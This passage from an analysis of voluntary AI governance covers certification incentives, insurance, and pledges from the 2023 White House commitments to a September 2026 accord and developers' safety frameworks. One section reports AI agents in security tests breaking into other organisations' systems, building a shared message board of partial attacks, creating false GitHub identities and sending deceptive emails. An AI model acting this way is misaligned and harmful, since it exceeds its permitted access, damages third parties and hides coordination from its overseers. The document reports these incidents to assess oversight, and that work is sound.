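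Maxwell and colleagues reach the same result in general form, finding that companies forestall regulation in fewer circumstances when they cannot coordinate. They conclude that competition law should let an industry agree on voluntary cuts. The handful of frontier developers should find it easier to coordinate than the thousands of businesses that use AI. Each frontier developer also has a larger p, because a disaster at any one of them could lead to a law that binds them all.

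Racing to release models raises c, the cost of meeting the standard. If meeting it delays a model by a month, and the lost month costs the developer 2, the total cost rises to 7. This exceeds the benefit of 6.5 in the first row, so the developer does not adopt the standard even under a serious threat. A delay costs most when rivals are about to release something similar, so the pressure to skip the standard is highest then.

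The model applies to an industry that wants to avoid a law, but some companies want one. Lyon describes how DuPont volunteered to stop making chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which helped to bring about a stricter treaty and a larger market for substitutes, where DuPont led. Such a company gains when its adoption makes regulation more likely. An AI developer that already tests its models thoroughly might likewise welcome a law that forces its rivals to pay for the same work. To cover these companies, the rule would need another term for the harm that regulation does to competitors.

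Lyon also argues that industries tend to regulate themselves when the threat of a law is strong, whereas American government programmes tend to appear when political resistance has made a law impossible. If companies expect a mild voluntary programme to follow the defeat of a bill, they have more reason to fight the bill and less reason to regulate themselves.

The American executive order on frontier AI of 2026 partly fits this description. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the order relies heavily on cooperation between government and developers and creates no safe harbour for those who take part. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in arguing that government review is not enough. But on 12 June 2026, within days of the order, the government took export-control action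 over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. Frontier developers therefore still face the threat of sudden measures by the executive branch, as well as laws that Congress might pass.

### Certificates as signals

A buyer who cannot inspect an AI company's security may look at its certificates instead. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such a substitute is informative. He studied employers, who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. His central condition is that the signal must be harder or more expensive for less capable people to acquire. If it is equally hard and expensive for everyone, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

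Spence illustrates this with two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's wage by 1. The less productive workers will not get that much education if y* is more than 1, because it would cost them more than the raise. The more productive workers will get it if y*/2 is less than 1, that is, if y* is less than 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

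In a simple example, a certificate lets a seller of AI software charge a price premium of 1, and each unit of effort needed to earn it costs a careless seller 1 and a careful seller 0.5. If the certificate takes 1.5 units, it costs the careless seller 1.5 and the careful one 0.75, so only the careful seller gains by getting it. If it takes 0.8 units, the careless seller gains too. Both then get certified, and buyers can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

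A careful company should find certification cheaper because it already keeps the inventories, test results and incident plans that an auditor wants to see, but how much cheaper depends on the audit. If the auditor mainly reads documents, a careless company can buy templates, fill them in and pass at almost the same cost. This is a particular danger with management-system standards, which concern procedures. The problem gets worse if certifiers compete for clients by offering quicker and easier audits, because this lowers the cost for careless companies too. Those companies can then benefit from the trust that careful ones have earned.

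Potoski and Prakash's data show that a certificate can fall short of Spence's ideal of separating good sites from bad ones. Sites that had always complied with air-pollution rules were as unlikely to join ISO 14001 as sites that had never complied, with a predicted chance of about 1% for both. The chance was highest, at about 1.8%, for sites that had been in breach roughly half the time. The researchers suggest that these sites may have had the most to gain from a better reputation. A buyer could reasonably have taken the certificate as a sign that a site was trying to improve, but not as proof that its record was already good.

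In Spence's model, employers also learn how productive their workers are after hiring them, and revise their beliefs if education turns out to predict productivity poorly. Buyers of AI products get less of this feedback because poor security is hard to see from outside. A worthless certificate could therefore keep its reputation for years, until a breach becomes public.

Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the more productive workers more and gives the employer no new information. Among AI companies, the burden may fall on small firms, because an audit is expensive relative to their income. If a careful start-up cannot afford the certificate, buyers may take it for a careless one. Yet start-ups need a signal most. Spence was writing about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas a large cloud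 provider sells to the same customers every year, and they can judge it on its record.

### What business buyers ask for

The large AI companies have obtained certificates even so, and pressure from business customers is a likely reason. A-LIGN's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* reports that potential customers are increasingly asking sales teams about AI. It predicts that ISO/IEC 42001 will become a basic condition of doing business within two years, and warns that companies that wait will lose deals. A-LIGN sells certification, so this is partly advertising, but the article plausibly explains the questions by saying that buyers may themselves be liable if a supplier handles AI badly.

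Better evidence comes from comparing companies that sell AI with companies that only use it. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* says that certification is less common among organisations that use AI only internally. The decision rule implies the same, because m is close to zero if no customer sees the certificate. BDO offers services related to the standard and would gain from telling every user of AI to get certified, so its admission that many do not is more credible than a sales forecast.

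The order in which companies announced their certificates fits this pattern. *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, a blog post by the security vendor Bright Defense, lists AWS in November 2024, Anthropic in January 2025, the data company Snowflake in June 2025 and the software company ServiceNow in December 2025. All of them sell to other businesses, but all are also large enough to pay for an audit easily, so the list cannot show whether high demand or low relative cost mattered more. The AWS certificate covered four named services, so buyers would have had to check whether it included the one they wanted.

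The first supplier to obtain a certificate may win customers from its rivals. Once most suppliers have it, the certificate no longer attracts new customers, but a supplier without it may drop off the buyer's list. m should therefore be the difference between a supplier's sales with and without the certificate at the time of the decision. This difference can stay large even after the certificate has stopped giving anyone an advantage.

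A government can act as a large customer that requires its suppliers to meet a standard. American federal agencies buy cloud services through a security programme called FedRAMP, which has required providers to show that they meet controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. No law makes a private company sell to the government, but one that wants the business has to accept the conditions. Other customers may get the same protections, because running one secure service is often cheaper than also maintaining a weaker version for everyone else. Agencies could create the same incentive for an AI standard by writing it into their contracts, though this would have little effect on a company that sells only to consumers.

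### AI exclusions and AI cover in insurance

Insurers can encourage adoption by charging certified companies less, and this discount is the i in the rule. They can also refuse to cover AI losses. Refusal became easier in January 2026, when optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard general-liability wording that the data company Verisk drafts for American insurers. If an insurer adds such an exclusion, the policyholder has to pay for losses such as a defamation claim over something its chatbot said. This raises l, because the company now saves its own money when good practice prevents a lawsuit.

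Specialist insurance gives companies a more direct reason to adopt a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and combines audits against it with insurance. If a business's ordinary policy excludes AI, adopting the standard can help it get cover it would otherwise lack, which may be worth far more than a discount.

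An insurer has good reason to check whether a standard works, because it loses money if certified companies cause as many claims as others. But it needs a long record of claims to find out, and the AI standards are still new. An insurer also risks receiving many claims at once, because thousands of businesses rely on the same few models. A flaw in one model could harm all the businesses that use it, however well each manages its own use of AI. Competition could also weaken insurers' checks if one insurer drops the audit to win customers. For these reasons, i is small in the table's example, although it could grow if insurers learn which practices reduce losses.

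### What the adoption surveys measure

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents the most direct figures on the two main voluntary standards, from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Asked what influenced their responsible-AI practices in 2025, 36% of respondents named ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% named the NIST AI RMF. Both were new entries in the list. The GDPR, a binding EU data protection law that was not written for AI, came first with 60%, down from 65% a year earlier.

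These percentages measure influence, which is much weaker than adoption. A manager might name the AI RMF after borrowing a few headings for an internal policy. Certification is much rarer. According to Bright Defense, the consultancy BCG said in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. BCG had an interest in seeming early, and its count may be wrong. But if it is even roughly right, only a tiny fraction of the companies that the standard influences had paid for an audit by then.

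In the McKinsey survey, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Respondents named gaps in knowledge (59%), budget constraints (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%) as the main obstacles. Regulatory uncertainty complicates the p × d term, because a company that cannot tell what the law will require may wait to avoid paying for the wrong standard.

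IAPP's *Can AI governance catch up to innovation* adds that the share of organisations reporting that responsible-AI policies had improved business outcomes rose by 7 percentage points. We would expect this if m were growing. But the companies were judging their own policies, and people who run a programme have reason to call it a success. The IAPP also gains if companies hire more privacy and AI governance staff, because it is a professional association for them.

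The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the IAPP and Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, draws on a spring 2024 IAPP survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. It found that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance, as were close to 90% of those already using AI. The share among all companies is probably lower, because people who answer a governance survey are more likely than others to work somewhere that takes governance seriously. "Working on AI governance" can also mean anything from a draft policy to a full department.

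In the survey, signs of a mature programme, such as confidence in complying with the EU's AI Act, were more common in organisations with larger revenues, adequate budgets and more exposure to regulation. Size helps because many of the costs of adoption are fixed. A company with 50 employees has to write much the same policies as one with 5,000, but has fewer sales over which to spread the expense. Exposure to regulation gives a company more reason to adopt. The survey cannot separate the two effects, since large companies are usually also more exposed to regulation.

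Some 61% of the same respondents named a lack of tangible metrics as a difficulty in reporting on AI governance, more than named any other. If a company's own staff cannot measure the benefit of a programme, customers and insurers will find it hard to reward the companies that run one well.

### Why some practices spread faster than others

A standard usually includes many practices, and a company can be keen to adopt some and reluctant to adopt others. Mueller and Yoo expect strong incentives to adopt standards that make products work together, because these bring a company customers and partners. For standards that mainly add costs, such as those against algorithmic bias, they suggest that governments keep the threat of regulation credible by monitoring the industry and periodically reviewing whether to intervene.

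Most of the benefit of security testing goes to the company that pays for it. A company that hires people to attack its own model finds flaws before criminals do, avoids the cost of a breach and can show the results to customers who ask about security. It therefore has reason to adopt testing even if it expects no new law and does not care what its rivals do.

Sharing information about incidents has the opposite pattern. Suppose that an AI company reports an attack in detail and loses 1 in staff time and bad publicity, while ten rivals use the report to avoid a loss of 0.5 each. Its rivals gain 5 in total and it gains nothing. These numbers are again invented, but a real company may do worse, because customers may take the report as a sign of weakness and plaintiffs may use it in court. In the rule, both m and l can be negative, and each company would like its rivals to share while it stays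 silent.

Public bodies can make sharing easier. The executive order of 2026 sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, which could spare companies from negotiating with each rival separately. Legal protection for those who report might also help, although the evidence from ISO 14001 is discouraging. About 25 American states had laws protecting firms that found violations through audits and promptly disclosed and corrected them. Potoski and Prakash found no significant difference in how likely sites were to join ISO 14001 between states with such protection and states without it. One possible reason is that the federal environmental agency opposed the protection, so firms could not be sure of escaping punishment. Joining a standard is also a different decision from reporting an incident, so this finding is only weak evidence about whether legal protection would encourage reporting.

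Published test results for AI models show a similar split. Stanford HAI compared what developers had reported for seven well-known models released in 2025. Almost all the models had published scores on shared tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming. On nine shared tests of safety and responsible AI, most scores were missing, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. A high programming score helps to sell a model, but few customers ask for safety scores, and publishing one that rivals can compare may expose a weakness.

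Incentives are only part of the explanation. Stanford HAI notes that developers run safety tests internally and that some qualities are hard to measure the same way for every use, since a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. But it adds that how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards is easier to measure across uses, and developers still varied widely in whether and how they reported it.

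Buyers could ask suppliers for comparable safety results before signing a contract, so that safety counts in their choice of supplier. They could also require suppliers to tell them about incidents. This would protect the buyer, but the supplier would still have no reason to warn its competitors.

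## Pledges negotiated between governments and AI developers

Governments have tried to create some of the missing incentives by asking frontier developers to make public promises. Since July 2023, the White House, the British and South Korean governments and the G7, a group of seven large democracies, have all published such pledges. The pledges share many duties, sometimes word for word, and differ mainly in which models they cover, whether they have a deadline and who sees the results.

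### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find flaws (red-teaming), and to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop ways to show users that AI had made an image or recording, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The last two commitments were to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

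Outsiders can check some of these promises, such as whether a company published a report with a new model and whether the report contains safety results. The promise to prioritise research is harder to check, because a company could do almost any amount and say that it had prioritised it. The commitment on model weights is more specific. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promise to store weights securely, limit access to staff who need it for their jobs and run a programme for detecting insider threats. That programme must match the protection the company gives its other valuable secrets, so a company with weak security throughout could claim to have kept this part of the promise. The labelling commitment has no date and covers only systems introduced after a company has developed a labelling method, so a company that is slow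 to develop one has longer before the commitment applies.

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. They therefore covered only the next generation of models, according to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

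Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the company's own previous best, whereas the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. Under the July wording, some of the newcomers might never have released a model that the commitments covered. For example, if the industry's best model scored 100 on a test of ability and a company's own best scored 60, a new model from that company that scored 70 would be covered only by the September version.

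The September text is looser in other places. Companies have to examine a danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for a maker of image-editing software, which has little reason to test whether its model can help someone make nerve agents, but the company itself decides what is relevant. Red-teaming and information sharing also have to be consistent with the company's contractual obligations, which it can partly control through the contracts it signs.

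Both groups intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. The Biden administration called them a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and said it would pursue legislation. Congress has not passed any such law, so on a plain reading the commitments still apply.

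### The Hiroshima code and its public reports

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 wrote the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists 11 actions. The G7 took much of the code from the White House commitments, including the passages on biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, often with only small changes in wording. It added sections on personal data and copyright, and recommended that companies disclose their risk management policies. It also recommended testing in secure environments, which the White House commitments had not covered and which became important in 2026.

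The code has no signatories, but any organisation may endorse it, including universities and public bodies. Most of its provisions use "should" or "are encouraged to". A few say that organisations "commit" to something, which is odd in a document that nobody signs. One passage rules out systems that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety, without defining a substantial risk.

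The G7 did, however, promise to develop ways of monitoring what organisations do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, now runs a reporting scheme in which organisations describe their practices online and the OECD publishes the answers. It launched the scheme on 7 February 2025, after a pilot with 20 organisations in 10 countries (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Nineteen organisations reported in the first round (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*). By the middle of 2026 more than 50 companies had pledged to report, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD had by then simplified the process for smaller firms and opened it to companies that deploy AI as well as those that build large models.

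The OECD's reporting system gives the public a single place to compare companies' answers on the Hiroshima code, which the White House commitments lack. But the OECD does not vouch for the answers. It lists participants under a Hiroshima brand and stresses that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Companies also pledge to the OECD only that they will report, so a company that honestly reports having no programme for insider threats has kept its pledge without following the code.

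### Seoul: a promise to stop

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which contain the most demanding promise in any of these pledges. The 16 original signatories came from more countries than the companies that signed the White House pledges. Besides the large American developers, they included Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu of China.

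The companies repeated the eight White House commitments almost word for word as "current best practices" and added new ones. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set in advance a threshold at which severe risk would be intolerable. It assesses its models against the threshold and monitors how close they are to it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards and assesses the risk that remains. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

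For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company could train it to refuse such requests and then test whether people can get round the refusals. If they easily can, and no other safeguard works, the company has promised to abandon the model.

Each company sets its own threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed it. It can change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. The signatories agreed that "it should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but did not commit to having anyone outside the company do so. They may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate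 to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

The companies promised to publish their thresholds and procedures in a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could therefore check whether they had met the deadline. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed shortly before the summit (MLex, 2025). By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models.

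An earlier promise contained fewer commitments that companies could be held to. At the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

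None of the three Chinese signatories was on METR's list of companies with a published framework. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close ties to the government, announced domestic safety commitments by 17 companies, including DeepSeek. These cover risk management, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research, so they are closer in content to the White House list than to the Seoul thresholds.

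### The American order of June 2026

President Trump made the next US attempt at government testing before release on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave a group of agencies 60 days to prepare two things.

One was a classified set of benchmarks for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of classified systems, consults other officials and then decides which models are above the threshold. The other was a voluntary framework, designed with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is likely to count as covered, give the government access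 to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before release to those partners, so the public launch may be much later. It is also a maximum, so a developer that gives officials access for only one day would meet the terms. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be covered. Yet both the 2023 White House commitments and the Hiroshima code list biological risks first among the dangers to test for.

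The order contains no procedure for dealing with a model that officials conclude is dangerous. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing such a model. On paper, a developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model despite a worrying result.

Developers seem to have influenced the terms. The final order was nearly identical to a leaked draft that Politico published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). One of the few differences was how long the government could have access. The draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order set the figure at 30, which is closer to what they wanted.

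### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 4 August, just after the 60 days ran out, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to the framework, and the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from people who were briefed on it and spoke to reporters.

The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, that are both state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. According to a person familiar with the briefing, officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Officials reportedly want to see a model when it is almost ready for launch, and a mix of officials will run the review rather than one agency. During the review,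 the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees may have only limited use of it. The limit on employees could be one of the more useful conditions, because developers often use new models internally before release, and most earlier proposals for oversight ignored this period.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Nolan found disagreement about whom this helps. Companies trying to catch up with the leaders might face fewer obstacles if they release open weights. But some open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because they seem to have government approval. Even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. The exclusion would also cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry the US government,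 those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, although a voluntary American review would probably have had little influence over those companies anyway.

Smaller developers complain more generally that officials met with a handful of dominant companies to discuss rules that may affect the whole market. This complaint is hard to judge without the text. A small company loses little by being left out of the review if it is a formality, but exclusion could be expensive if agencies and large customers begin to treat the review as a mark of quality. Lacking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be expensive in the same way when all of a company's rivals have one.

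Some critics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours light regulation, thought the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has proposed a rival system in Congress, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public view.

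### Agents that broke into other companies' systems

That same summer, developers disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other organisations, the best known of which was Hugging Face. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI's security researchers explained part of what had happened. In early May, agents in a test of an unreleased model were struggling to complete security tasks under the normal constraints and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. According to the account of the talk that Nolan cites, this gradually became a kind of message board where agents shared partly finished attacks and handed tasks to each other.

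Meta's incident began with a setup mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, that gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access during a cybersecurity test. The model found a weakness in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running risky software, because the internet connection was already open. Anthropic eventually reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

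In July, Britain's government-run AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, so the results do not show how often the public versions would do the same. It also traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so the total is less striking than it first appears.

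The incidents exposed a weakness in the earlier pledges. Companies had promised to test models thoroughly before release, but most of the harm occurred during such tests. Only the Hiroshima code covered in any detail where testing should take place, and it had the softest wording of the pledges. More testing would not have helped unless someone had also checked the test environment. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face hack.

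### The White House accord of September 2026

The same day, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord is two pages long, including a signature page.

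Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, similar to those a listed company uses to check its accounts. The innermost layer is a set of controls that monitor a model's abilities, its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), and risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, during both training and deployment. These controls should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Next, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the problems they reveal get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on their findings.

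If all four layers had worked at the time of the Meta incident, monitoring would have shown that the model was online, and the internal team might have found the faulty set-up before the test began. An auditor could have asked why the company relied on a contractor's configuration without checking it. The board committee would have heard about the case even if managers wanted to keep it quiet. The design is sensible and covers supervision in more detail than any earlier pledge. But like a management-system standard, the accord covers how a company organises its checks, and it sets no level of risk at which the company must stop.

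All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, which do include a promise to stop. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both those commitments and the July 2023 ones, but did not sign the accord. No company from outside the United States signed it either. Microsoft's absence is more surprising because it had taken part in the August meeting on the testing framework.

Trump justified calling the accord "morally binding" by saying that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."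 The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord set no dates. A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was assigned to carry it out under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force began work in October with a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

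On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening on social media. The table follows Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
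| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of directors to meet and review compliance |

These are the most specific dates in any of the pledges. An outsider should be able to find out whether a company has named an auditor by 31 December. The auditor's task is much less clear. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have not settled who counts as independent, which is also a problem in other kinds of audit. The controls are supposed to monitor "key areas" that nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American news site Semafor.

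The dates are also in an awkward order, since companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would check. This could be an advantage if the auditors help improve the standards, though they would then be judging their own advice. More probably, the auditors will spend their first weeks waiting, and a company will be able to report that it met the first deadline before anyone has examined its controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker still, because a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has technically complied.

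### How the pledges compare

| Pledge | Who has joined | Most specific duty | Deadline | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies in two groups | Publish safety results for significant new models | None | The public |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | No signatories, but more than 50 companies have pledged to report | Publish reports on new systems and keep them up to date | None for the 11 actions | The public, through the OECD |
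| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Abandon a model if its risks stay above a set threshold | Safety framework by February 2025 | The public, apart from sensitive details |
| August 2026 framework | Companies at the White House meeting; full list unpublished | Give the government a model for up to 30 days | Before release to trusted partners | Government officials |
| Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | The company's board committee |

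None of these pledges carries a fine or names a body that could impose one. The Seoul signatories say what they "will" do, whereas the Hiroshima code and the accord mostly set out what companies "should" do. A precisely worded pledge can still demand little. For example, a pledge to "hire an external auditor by 31 December" would be easy to check and fairly easy to satisfy. The Seoul promise to abandon a dangerous model could cost a company billions of dollars, but an outsider would struggle to prove that the company had broken it.

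In 2023 and 2024, companies pledged to publish test results and policies, with limited outside checks on their accuracy. The 2026 arrangements involve auditors, officials and directors, who can see much more than the public can, but the known terms do not require any of them to publish what they find. This may make faults easier to find, because a good auditor with access to a company's systems will learn more than a reader of its reports. But it weakens accountability, because customers, journalists and legislators cannot react to findings they never see. Publishing a short version of each audit would restore much of that accountability at little cost, and companies already accept similar publicity for their financial accounts.

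### The case for pledges and the case against

Speed is the best argument for negotiated pledges. The August framework took about nine weeks from order to agreement, while the first European standard supporting the AI Act took more than three years. Washington had no better law ready to pass. Johnson said on the day of the accord that technological change had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", and Trump opposed federal legislation. A pledge can also cover matters that legislators do not yet understand well enough to regulate, and companies can revise it when a test turns out to be useless. For similar reasons, Londono regards the accord as a positive step in many ways, but accepts that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

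Defenders also describe the pledges as a beginning. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* reported that Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, called the 2023 commitments a "small but positive first step", and that Paul Barrett of New York University also saw them as a first step. Three years later, Zuckerberg said of the accord, "this is a start". The accord's external audits and board committees do go beyond what the companies promised in 2023. But the Biden administration presented its commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, whereas the accord's signatories say only that a law may eventually make sense.

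Critics reply that without a penalty or an enforcer, a company will keep a promise only as long as it is convenient. Trump answered that the companies would police each other. This seems unlikely to work well, because a developer can rarely see inside a rival's test environment. Three of the six signatories had also recently disclosed unauthorised access by their own models, so they have little reason to criticise a rival publicly for the same thing. Rivals could still help if they agreed on a common format for incident reports, because an unusually short report would then stand out.

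The negotiations were also closed, which probably made agreement quicker because a few executives can settle terms faster than a standards committee. But the same companies will now meet to write standards that smaller competitors may have to follow, and neither users nor the organisations the agents attacked, such as Hugging Face, are guaranteed a representative in the discussion.

The companies still face pressure. Ten days after the June order, the government used export controls against Anthropic's latest models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before the release of an advanced model would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, a developer that declines a voluntary review takes a real risk that depends on the judgement of a few officials. The developer has no written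 rule to consult and no licence decision to challenge in court.

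## Safety policies that AI companies write for themselves

The safety policies that frontier developers write for themselves are public, unlike the White House's testing framework. The three best-known policies are older than the promise companies made in Seoul to publish them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. All three companies have since rewritten their policies, as they are free to do.

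### From a dangerous capability to a decision

A company safety framework follows the steps in the Seoul commitments. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability and tests new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company applies safeguards or holds the model back. The framework should also record who decides. OpenAI's Astra model went through these steps in August and September 2026.

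OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

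*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work on the model and ran more tests. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

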